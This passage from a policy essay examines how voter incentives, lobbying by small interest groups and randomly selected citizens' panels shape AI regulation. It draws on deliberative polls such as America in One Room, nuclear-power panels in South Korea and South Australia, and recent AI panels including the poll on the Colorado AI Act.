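Much of this applies to AI. If a test stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, the people it protected don't know they were in danger, and the official who insisted on the test can't prove that anything would have gone wrong. The company, however, can easily point to the delay. After a large cyberattack, by contrast, a government could send money and engineers to hospitals in front of the cameras.

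The $15 figure cannot be applied to AI. Floods and storms happen often enough for researchers to measure what preparedness saves, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Voters don't think the president causes hurricanes, but they could hold the administration responsible for an AI accident, because since August 2026 it has had a say in which models companies release. That would give officials a stronger motive to prevent AI accidents than to prepare for floods, at least for accidents that voters would hear about. Fear of losing votes would not give them a motive to prevent a catastrophe so severe that no election follows.

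The data centre votes show that people will sometimes act before any harm occurs, since most of the votes were against buildings that did not yet exist. The voters could picture what they were preventing, and they voted on it directly. By contrast, the voters Healy and Malhotra studied had to notice preparedness spending themselves and remember it when choosing a president.

### Small groups with large stakes

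The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose often defeats a much larger group whose members each have a little to gain. A hypothetical safety bill would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and spare 330 million Americans an average of $30 each in expected harm. The public would gain $9.9 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so on these figures the bill should pass.

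If a $50 million campaign would lower the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, it would be worth $100 million to each company, so any one of them would gain by paying for all of it. An equally effective campaign for the bill would be worth $3 to each citizen, or almost $1 billion in all. But a citizen who gives $3 barely changes the campaign's chances, and would benefit from the bill just as much without giving. Olson argued that large groups therefore tend to stay unorganised unless they can compel people to contribute, as a tax does, or offer benefits only to members, such as a professional association's insurance.

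The fundraising of 2026 fits this pattern well. A few investors and executives supplied much of Leading the Future's money. Its purpose, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), was to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. The local campaigns against data centres also fit, because the neighbours of a proposed site are a small group with much at stake and are easy to organise. In Wilmington, opponents of a $6 billion project needed only 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote and filed 1,529.

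The candidates' defeats are compatible with Olson's theory, which is mainly about who organises and pays. Elections are the part of politics where the number of people on each side matters most. A company's money may have more influence when Congress is writing the details of a bill and hardly anyone is watching. Leading the Future's spending on safe seats fits this explanation, because it helped candidates who were almost certain to be in Congress when those details were written.

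Public First fits Olson's theory less well. Olson would expect the public's interest in safe models to go unfunded because it is spread thinly over everyone, yet in the New York primary the side favoring stronger safety rules had more money. Much of Public First's backing, however, came from Anthropic and its leaders rather than from millions of small contributions. Those leaders may sincerely want safer AI, but they also run a frontier company that the rules would bind.

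## How panels of randomly chosen citizens work, and what their members learn

Voters in the 2026 midterms had to learn about AI in their own time, and much of what reached them came from advertisers. A mini-public, a panel of randomly chosen citizens, pays its members for their time, briefs them and brings them together with people who disagree with them. Public bodies have often used these panels. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted 733 held between 1986 and October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*.

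### From the invitation to the final questionnaire

Organisers usually invite many more people than they need, because most will refuse. They then fill the places by stratified lottery, setting a quota for each type of person, such as women under 35 or men without a degree, and drawing names at random to meet each quota. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes panels of this kind to decide what companies may do with personal data, and lists race and income among the traits that organisers typically match.

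A fair lottery achieves little if only people with free weekends and spare cash can accept a place. Organisers of deliberative polls therefore pay members a fee and cover their travel and hotel. A Stanford University team planning an online poll in California also intended to pay for child and elder care and to speed up slow internet connections, according to Zócalo Public Square's *This Poll Makes You Deliberate*.

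The later steps are easiest to follow in America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas from September 19 to 22, 2019, and described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). Participants first answered an ordinary opinion survey. They then received a booklet and short videos with the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked these materials.

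In Dallas, participants met in groups of about 13 for 90 minutes at a time. Each group had a moderator, who was meant to raise both sides' arguments without revealing a personal view. The group agreed on questions, and its members put them to disagreeing experts in sessions that all participants attended. Groups could also send factual questions to neutral fact checkers. Before leaving on Sunday, participants answered the first survey again in private.

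A citizens' assembly goes through similar stages but takes longer. The one in British Columbia, for example, had about 160 members who met over successive weekends and produced a joint recommendation. A government can act on a joint recommendation more easily than on a set of averages, but some members may have signed a compromise they privately dislike. The deliberative poll avoids this problem because organisers forbid shows of hands and don't ask for a joint decision.

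Larger panels also measure opinion more precisely. A random sample of 500 people is accurate to within about four percentage points, and a sample of 100 only to within about ten. A 55 to 45 split in an assembly of 100 is therefore weak evidence of which side an informed public would take.

### One voice in ten

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the deliberative poll in 1988, says the method overcomes rational ignorance. He told Zócalo Public Square that each member has "one voice in a small group of 10" instead of one in millions. Fishkin and colleagues add that citizens normally have as little reason to weigh arguments as to collect facts. In a 90-minute session with 13 people, each person could speak to the other twelve for about seven minutes.

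Downs's argument is about having a vote on the outcome, which is different from having a voice in a small group. Suppose a panel of 101 citizens votes on AI policy. If every possible split of the other 100 votes is equally likely, the chance of a tie that leaves the decision to one member is 1 in 101. The chance that this member's vote changes what the government does is 1 in 101 multiplied by the chance that the government changes course on the panel's advice.

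The table uses the earlier example, in which studying has a 10% chance of correcting a member's vote. The right policy is worth $10,000 to a selfish member. A member who counts everybody's benefit values it at $100 for each of 330 million Americans.

| Position | Chance of deciding the policy | Return on study, own benefit only | Return on study, everyone's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average voter for president | 1 in 60 million | Under 0.002 cents | $55 |
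| Member of a panel whose vote is binding | About 1 in 100 | $10 | $33 million |
| Member of a panel with a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing policy | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 cent | $33,000 |
| Member of a panel that the government is certain to ignore | None | Nothing | Nothing |

Study cost $400 in that example, so a member who cared only about personal gain would lose by studying, even on a panel with binding power. For a member who cares about other people, a place on the panel can make study worthwhile, as long as the chance of influencing policy is above about 1 in 80,000. But if the government is certain to ignore the panel, its members have less influence over policy than a voter in Oklahoma.

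Most deliberative polls have little direct connection to a political decision. Participants do not vote at the end, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, "since no political authority is waiting for their judgment". But Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) say in *Deliberative Distortions?* that a number of these polls have affected later decisions by other bodies.

Fishkin and colleagues also offer an explanation for members' effort that doesn't depend on anyone acting on the result. They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect others to judge them or ask for their reasons. A member who has to explain a view on immigration to twelve strangers therefore has a reason to be accurate, whatever Congress does. The fee and the briefing also remove most of the burden of learning. This explanation fits Jeffrey Friedman's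 view that voters don't calculate their odds of affecting the outcome, and it probably explains better why the method works. It implies that a panel without power can still educate its members, but can't achieve anything else.

### What changed in Dallas

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters for America in One Room, and all but three stayed to the end. It also recruited a control group of 844 voters, who answered the same questions over the same period but had no briefing or organised discussions. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table gives average ratings for some of the proposals on which the parties were furthest apart.

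| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 7.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Give more visas to low-skilled workers | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a 12-country trade agreement | 4.2 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
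| Give every newborn a government bond to spend at 18 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Cut corporate tax from 21% to 15% | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Over a single weekend, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79% to 40%, and the share of Democrats who supported the bond for newborns fell from 62% to 21%. The control group hardly changed, so news events cannot explain the results.

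Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised between the parties. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of these. People who had started at 0 or 10 also moderated, though they could only move toward the middle. Participants also came to like the other party more. On a scale where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35.

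Participants from both parties became more favourable to the trade agreement and more opposed to the corporate tax cut, rather than simply moving towards the middle. But discussion brought the parties no closer on a Green New Deal or on expanding oil and gas production.

### A year later

Most changes in policy opinion faded within ten months. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, repeated the policy questions in July 2020. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' averages.

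| Subject | Before the weekend | Straight after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

About 70% of the shift on immigration and more than 80% of the shift on foreign policy had disappeared. After accounting for changes in the control group, there was no clear long-term effect on opinions. The warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

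Fishkin and colleagues reply that this does not matter for a consultation, which is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. That seems right, since courts don't reopen a trial because the jurors have forgotten the evidence a year later. But it does matter for anyone who hopes that panels will gradually produce a better-informed electorate, because participants went home to the same news sources and friends.

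The follow-up also showed that in October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among participants but by only four in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and became more confident that their opinions were worth hearing.

Much of that gap probably existed before anyone went to Dallas. From the start, the participants were better educated than the control group and, on average, a third of a point more liberal on the policy scale. Most of them voted much as predicted from characteristics recorded before the event. The exceptions were mainly people a little to the left of the scale's midpoint, especially women and those without a degree. By a further estimate, the weekend's opinion changes raised the average chance of voting for Biden by about two percentage points,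 and by about five in that middle group. The weekend may well have changed some votes, but far too few to explain a 24-point gap.

Fishkin's team found a similar pattern after a larger online event on climate and energy in 2021. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that a year later, participants who considered climate change important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, whereas in the control group the two opinions were hardly related. Participants and the control group did not differ in this way on crime, which nobody had discussed at the event. This is fairly good evidence that discussing a subject can help people connect it to their vote.

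### What members learn, and from what

Panel members who change their minds have not necessarily learned anything, since people can also talk each other into mistakes. There is less evidence on what members learn than on how their opinions change, but most of it is encouraging. Luskin and colleagues cite several earlier studies suggesting that members learn a good deal of information, much of it unwelcome to their own side.

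Some of the corrections in Dallas were factual. Bzdek, in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, draws on Fishkin's own account of the immigration sessions. Many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed a lot of crime. They learned that these immigrants pay sales and social security taxes and have low crime rates. Democrats learned what the bond for newborns would cost.

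The 2021 climate event measured beliefs more systematically. Its 962 participants and a control group of 661 rated their agreement with four statements about climate change. Agreement rose among participants but not in the control group, and it rose most among those who had been most opposed to climate policies. Supporters of mini-publics would hope for this result, because the people with the most to learn changed their views the most. However, the statements were about whether climate change is a problem, so agreement with them reflects judgement as well as knowledge.

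At the end of the America in One Room weekend, participants were no better at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate, which the sessions had not covered. Ten months later they were better at it than the control group, apparently because they had been following the news. This is the best sign that the event gave some people a lasting habit of learning, although the test of general political knowledge had only two questions.

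In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) used a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, to separate what members learn in the briefing from what they learn in the discussion. Participants discussed expanding the local airport, which people had argued about for years, and sharing revenue between towns, which few had thought about. Half discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half started with the airport.

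Halfway through, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing and had chatted to the same people over coffee, but only half had formally discussed revenue sharing. Any difference between the halves at that point must come from the formal sessions or from chance. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised experiments, reports that the sessions caused most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing. They had a smaller effect on opinion about the airport, probably because people had already heard the arguments.

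Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment and a later one by Justin Sandefur and others as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all. In the University of Maryland's simulations on AI, support for regulation was likewise similar with and without a briefing. But the New Haven result comes from only 133 people. The formal sessions also included questions to experts, so the experiment cannot show whether members learned more from the experts or from each other. It also measured attitudes, and reading may teach people facts without changing their opinions.

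If discussion accounts for most of a panel's effect on its members, sending every voter a good leaflet about AI would be a poor substitute. The difference between the two New Haven subjects also matters for AI, because most people have never argued about safety tests or licences for frontier models. A panel on these subjects would probably change its members' minds a great deal, so it matters more who takes part and who briefs them.

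### Who accepts the invitation

Few of the people organisers approach take part. In New Haven, according to J-PAL, 133 of the 1,032 people researchers had interviewed took part, or about 13%. America in One Room drew its participants from AmeriSpeak, NORC's standing survey panel. Dennis, Costanzo and Dutwin (2020) put the response rate for recruiting that panel at 34%, so most of the people NORC approached were not on it when invitations to Dallas went out.

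Quotas for age, sex and education can't fully correct for differences in who accepts an invitation. Suppose 30% of the public is very worried about AI, and a fifth of these people agree to join an AI panel, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Worried people would then make up 46% of those who accept. If they were spread evenly across ages, sexes and levels of education, a panel that matched the population on those traits would still be 46% worried. To correct the imbalance, organisers would have to ask about worry in advance and set a quota for it.

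Luskin and colleagues concede that even careful samples tend to under-represent men, young people, the less educated, people on the margins of society, and those who know and care least about the topic. The shortage of this last group is the most troubling here, because a method that mostly attracts people interested in politics has not been tested on those who are least interested.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that the Dallas participants resembled the control group in the ways that mattered. The two groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and they were equally willing to believe that their opponents had good reasons. This is a useful check, but both groups came from AmeriSpeak, so it cannot show how people who join survey panels differ from people who refuse. A better reply is that the Dallas event seems to have had its largest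 lasting effects on participants who started with little political knowledge. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* also argues that a good random sample is likely to be more representative than the voters in a low-turnout election. Many local votes have low turnout, including some on data centres.

### Confident speakers

In group discussions, a few confident people may do most of the talking and win most of the arguments. Luskin and colleagues tested a version of this concern with data from 21 deliberative polls in Britain, the United States, Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union. The data covered 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. For each combination, they checked whether the group's average opinion had moved towards the initial view of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members.

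If advantaged members dominated, groups should have moved towards their views well over half the time. They did so in only 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the type of advantage. The average person moved by about a fifth of the scale, so a lack of movement doesn't explain this result. Luskin and colleagues also cite work by Alice Siu, one of Fishkin's co-authors, which found that advantaged and disadvantaged members spoke for about the same length of time.

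These results rule out routine domination by men, graduates and the well-off, but not by confident speakers from other backgrounds. A persuasive retired bus driver with no degree could win over an entire group, and this would appear in the data as the opposite of domination. Averages over thousands of cases can also hide groups in which one person ran the discussion. The Stanford team's online platform limits talkative members by cutting speakers off after 45 seconds, and it prompts quiet people to contribute.

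Fishkin co-wrote the 21-poll study, as he did most research on deliberative polls, and he has an obvious interest in the method's success. He and his co-authors say that other kinds of mini-public sometimes produce strong conformity. They suspect this is because members who must reach a joint decision have a reason to side with whichever group is ahead. The reassuring figures on deliberative polls may therefore not hold for citizens' assemblies, which Landemore and Tang propose for questions about the pace of AI.

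### Like-minded groups

The law professor Cass Sunstein raised a different worry in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), arguing that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. People who lean the same way mostly hear arguments for their own side, and many adjust their opinions to keep the approval of the others.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group came from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative, widening the gap between the two cities. Opinions within each group also grew more alike.

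Organisers of deliberative polls answer that their groups are mixed, their briefings balanced and their questionnaires private. Private questionnaires seem a weak protection on their own. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme after discussion, so people had changed their minds rather than merely being polite.

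Mixed groups and balanced briefings seem to work much better. In the 21 deliberative polls, groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases, and the average shift was slightly towards the middle. Sunstein (2000) conceded that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and credited the materials they receive. In a large randomised experiment, researchers outside Fishkin's circle found that members of small groups persuaded one another without the polarisation that Sunstein's law predicts (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019, *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*).

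This defence is weaker for AI, because a lottery produces mixed groups only when the public is divided, and on AI most of the public leans the same way. Only 2% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly, so a random group of 13 would have a 77% chance of including nobody with that view. On such questions, randomly chosen groups would resemble Sunstein's Boulder groups more than the groups in Dallas. The case for going faster would have to come from the briefing, the experts and the moderator.

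### Who writes the briefing, and who pays

Organisers have power over a panel because they choose the question, the options, the arguments in the briefing and the experts. An AI panel that had to choose between two ways of reporting accidents could not recommend a pause, even if its members wanted one. Interested parties can also provide the money. The partners of the New Haven poll included a bank, a mortgage company and a regional water authority as well as charitable foundations, and the Helena Group Foundation funded the study of America in One Room.

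Fishkin's answer is to give opponents some of the control. He told Zócalo Public Square that campaigns on both sides of a ballot measure take part because they want their best case heard, and that each side has a strong reason to object if the other makes false claims. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Participants would be less likely to notice bias in the briefing booklet, though, because they lacked the knowledge needed to spot omissions.

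The direction of the changes is a better test. Participants in Dallas moved to the left on immigration, foreign policy, health care and the environment, and to the right on the economy. An organiser with a simple party bias is unlikely to have produced that pattern. The pattern doesn't rule out different slants on different subjects, though, and Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of issues affects which way a panel moves overall. To measure the briefing's influence directly, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups booklets by different authors and compare the results. Neither the Dallas nor the New Haven study did this.

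A balanced briefing on frontier AI would be harder to write than one on the minimum wage. Labour economists on both sides can look up the same wage statistics, but an AI company may be the only one that knows how its unreleased model did in safety tests. Critics on an advisory committee could make sure the briefing included their arguments and still be unable to check the company's figures. If the company also paid for the panel, it would have influence over both the question the panel was asked and the evidence it was given.

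### Ignorance and bias

A panel can clearly reduce its members' ignorance. It is harder to establish whether it also removes systematic bias, because that requires knowing which way the public errs. Several of the Dallas proposals are a possible place to look, because they bear on the anti-foreign and anti-market biases that Caplan described when he compared economists with the public.

On trade and immigration, the participants moved strongly towards economists' views. The share of Republicans who wanted to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership rose from 23% to 62%, and the share of Democrats from 66% to 88%. Members of both parties also became more favourable to visas for low-skilled workers. On markets, the result was mixed. Democrats became less supportive of a $15 minimum wage, a wealth tax and free college tuition, but members of both parties became more opposed to cutting corporate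 tax. The mixed result is some evidence that the participants did not simply adopt the experts' views.

The reversal over the next ten months fits Caplan's theory of rational irrationality rather well. In Dallas, a member with a comfortable but false belief about immigrants risked looking foolish in front of a dozen people, some of whom had undocumented relatives or friends. At home, that risk was gone. But the bitter election campaign that participants returned to, or ordinary forgetting, could also explain the reversal. Researchers could test whether forgetting was the reason by repeating the factual questions. If people still knew that undocumented immigrants pay taxes but had gone back to their old opinions, forgetting would not explain the change.

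Even a perfectly run panel can correct only the mistakes that someone involved can challenge. Republicans and Democrats arrived in Dallas with different errors, and each could point out the other's. When everyone shares an error, including the experts and whoever wrote the briefing, discussion cannot correct it. A larger panel would not help, because all its members would have read the same booklet. For example, even the experts' forecasts of AI progress from spring 2026 were probably too cautious. A panel that heard from them in April would have come closer to the truth than the rest of the public but still have underestimated what AI could do by December.

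## What panels concluded on nuclear power and on AI

Governments have sometimes asked randomly chosen citizens to judge a technology that could cause a disaster. In 2016 a jury in South Australia considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste, and in 2017 a panel in South Korea considered whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Both groups had to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against money and jobs, relying on technical claims that few members could check. A panel on frontier AI would face a similar difficulty.

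### South Korea's reactors

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the work was 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. When Moon stopped it, critics complained about the wasted money and lost jobs. Moon responded by putting the question to a deliberative poll and promising to follow its result.

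Organisers phoned about 20,000 people and drew 500 by lottery from the 5,000 to 6,000 who were willing to take part. They set quotas for sex, age and opinion on the reactors. The opinion quota kept people with strong views on one side from filling the panel. Of the 500 people chosen, 471 stayed to the end.

Members had 33 days to study and discuss the question. Supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter of a 70-page sourcebook, and a random half of the copies had the two chapters in reverse order. Experts checked the chapters' figures but not their other arguments. Members could also watch 11 video lectures and send questions to experts on both sides. In mid-October they met for three days and talked in groups of nine or ten.

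*The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) compares members' opinions at the start and end of those three days. The table gives the number of people.

| Opinion before the meeting | Halt afterwards | Resume afterwards | Undecided afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt construction | 147 | 3 | 3 | 153 |
| Resume construction | 8 | 198 | 3 | 209 |
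| Undecided | 36 | 64 | 9 | 109 |
| Total | 191 | 265 | 15 | 471 |

Of the 362 members who arrived with an opinion, only 11 changed sides, eight of them to oppose the reactors. Nearly all the change came from undecided members, who split in much the same proportion as everyone else. Among members with an opinion, support for resuming construction was 58% both before and after the meeting.

The reading and lectures may have had a larger effect, because members had studied for about a month before the first of these two surveys. But the study had no control group, so it could not separate the panel's effect from that of the debates on national television.

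In the official verdict, 59.5% of panelists backed finishing the two reactors. But 53.2% also wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run, while 35.5% wanted to keep relying on it. A yes-or-no referendum on the two reactors would not have recorded this long-run preference. Moon accepted both parts of the verdict, resuming construction and ruling out new reactors.

The members put in the effort. The participation rate for the video lectures was 92%, and only seven of the people who came to the orientation dropped out. The president had promised to obey the result, which may have motivated them if people study harder when their votes count. But the promise may not have been the reason, since almost nobody left the America in One Room weekend in Dallas either, and that event had no power.

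Some commentators thought that halting construction beforehand had pressured members to vote against the reactors, but the panel still supported them. Members complained that an hour was too short for a discussion among nine or ten people, especially as each group had to spend part of it agreeing on questions for the experts. Public argument continued after the decision, and Participedia cites a 2018 study of university students that found a sharp rise in opposition to nuclear power.

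Deliberative polls on nuclear power do not always favour reactors. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean panel with one that Japan's government held in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, in which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The Japanese panel discussed the country's energy goals for 2030, whereas the Korean panel had to decide about two reactors that had already cost a great deal of money. Both panels leaned away from nuclear power in the longer term.

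### South Australia's waste store

About 350 people sat on South Australia's jury for six days over three weekends. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had found that storing foreign nuclear waste could earn the state about $100 billion. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that jurors had to say "under what circumstances, if any" the state could pursue the idea. This wording let them attach conditions, such as a particular site or an independent regulator.

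Two-thirds of the jurors refused to support the proposed nuclear dump under any circumstances. SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* puts the share at 70% and reports that the majority had doubts about safety and cost and did not trust the government to build, run and regulate the site. They also gave weight to the strong objections of Indigenous communities, and they thought the promised billions rested on "assumptions with little support". The verdict does not show how many jurors had changed their minds.

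The head of Business SA, a business group, said the subject was too technical for a jury, which would be better suited to local matters such as speed limits. The losing side of a verdict often says this kind of thing, but one of the jurors agreed, which is more telling. According to SBS's *Nuclear dump 'too complex for SA jury'*, she nevertheless believed that the result reflected the community's negative feelings about the idea. If she was right on both counts, the jury mainly measured public opinion, which a poll could have done for less money.

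### Facts or trust

The South Australians' objections were partly about facts and partly about trust. An economist could test the revenue forecast, and a jury does something useful if it finds the forecast's assumptions weak. But even good geological evidence can't show whether a government will still be inspecting the site properly in fifty years. Ordinary citizens may be nearly as good as experts at judging the government's reliability, since they have watched it run other things.

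Trust in institutions also played a part in South Korea, though less visibly. On a scale from 1 to 7, members rated the reliability of information from the government, nuclear experts, plant operators, civic groups and the media at 4.61 on average, a little above the midpoint. They rated the fairness of the panel at 5.65. A majority then voted to finish the reactors, so moderate trust in the authorities does not always lead a panel to refuse.

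Members who considered the panel fairer were more likely to have changed their opinion, and *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness* treats fairness as the cause. The reverse is also possible, because researchers asked about fairness after the discussions. Most of the members counted as changing their opinion had gone from undecided to decided, and they may have considered the panel fair because it had helped them reach an answer.

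Korean members also rated safety as the most important consideration, at 6.7 out of 7, ahead of a stable electricity supply (6.33) and the environment (6.29). All three scores are so close to the maximum that they are weak evidence of what members would give up for safety. The vote is better evidence, as most members presumably thought either that the reactors were safe enough or that abandoning them would waste too much money.

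The panels may have reached opposite verdicts because South Korea had run reactors for decades, so panel members there could consider a record that included accidents. The South Australians had to imagine a waste industry and a regulator that did not yet exist. Frontier AI is closer to the South Australian case, because Congress has not yet created the regulator that current bills propose, and most Americans do not trust the government to regulate AI. An AI panel might therefore reject a sensible safety plan because its members distrust whoever would carry it out. It might also refuse to let a company release a model that the company had tested well.

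### Panels that companies paid attention to

The table lists five panels that have discussed AI. A Norwegian deliberative poll by Arnesen and colleagues dealt with another subject, the use of AI in public decisions.

| Panel | Members | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on generative AI, reported in 2024 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should treat their users |
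| Poll on the Colorado AI Act, October 2025 | 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado | Rules for software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care |
| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | What AI agents should do on a user's behalf |
| Citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 people | AI in Swiss society |
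| Civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, spring 2026 | 29 people | How the county government should use AI |

Meta's forum was a deliberative poll with a control group in each country. Members met by video in 166 AI-moderated groups of about ten. *Navigating the Future of AI*, an announcement from Stanford's CDDRL, which houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists some of the ten questions they discussed. These included which sources chatbots should draw on, whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations and online activity, whether they should seem human, and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

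Afterwards, members had a more positive view of AI's impact, especially those who had known little about it before. The views of people who used AI and people who didn't also moved closer together. Both changes fit the idea that some dislike of AI comes from unfamiliarity. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) gives the full results. Its contributors include James Fishkin and Alice Siu, so the people who run the method also judged its success.

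A company could easily act on the answers to Meta's questions. If most people object to a chatbot using their browsing history, for example, engineers can switch that feature off. But the questions were about features of a product Meta had already decided to build. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* presents a further analysis of Meta's forums as a way to examine consent, security and privacy, which are also mainly problems for individual users.

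Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* lists six companies that backed the forum on AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user): Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest models, were not among them. Outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance and accuracy.

Members were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. They became open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for the user's approval before acting. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms rather than assume them. The advice about approval is useful because a company could build that step fairly quickly.

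Stanford's announcement gives no percentages, so it is harder to tell how strongly members felt. "Caution" could describe the view of a bare majority or of almost everyone. The companies also had little to fear from the result. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the opinions "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", naming security, privacy and safeguards. She may be right, but a panel that confirms a company's existing priorities does not show how the company would respond to an unwelcome verdict.

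### The Colorado AI Act

The Colorado poll dealt with a real law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll with control groups of 273 people nationwide and 67 from Colorado. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use AI. The lab's summary lists these topics but includes no results on how opinions changed. The Colorado group could have given only a rough idea of opinion in the state, because a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

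Colorado passed the Act in 2024 to regulate "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. The poll was about software that predicts and ranks, not generative AI such as chatbots, so even if members had endorsed every clause, they would have decided nothing about the release of frontier models.

When the poll took place, companies had already criticised the law and attempts to amend it had stalled, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). In August 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Governor Jared Polis then set up a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies to negotiate a replacement.

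The federal government also applied pressure. In December 2025 a presidential order criticised state laws against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against the Colorado law. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad support from both parties.

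| | Act of 2024 | Replacement of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Companies must take care to avoid discrimination by AI systems | Existing discrimination laws apply |
| Before a company uses the software | Impact assessment, written risk policy and notice to consumers | Notice to consumers |
| After a decision that harms someone | An explanation, a chance to correct personal data, and an appeal with review by a human if technically feasible | Access to personal data, a chance to correct it and review by a human |
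| Start date | June 30, 2026, after one delay | January 1, 2027 |

The new law is weaker in the part that resembles safety regulation. Companies no longer have to look for problems before they use a system, but they must still help people who complain afterwards. They have 30 days to respond to a consumer's request, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff. Both laws offer some form of human review. Someone who loses a job because of faulty software may care more about that review than about an assessment they would never have read, though it helps only people who know they have been harmed.

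Colorado's voters do not seem to have asked for this change. In the University of Maryland's survey of one Colorado district, large majorities wanted tests of new programs and government audits of those already in use. These proposals were stricter than the old law's requirement that companies assess themselves, which the legislature nevertheless removed.

The events in Colorado fit fairly well with Mancur Olson's argument about small groups with large stakes. The organised interests in the working group negotiated the new text, while the 52 randomly selected residents discussed the old one. However, the working group included consumer advocates as well as companies.

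Even the replacement may not survive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law might override it. Because the original Act was replaced, a poll on its provisions was out of date about seven months after it took place. This is a serious problem for panels on AI, because an answer about a specific law may soon be out of date, while legislators can interpret an answer about general principles as they like.

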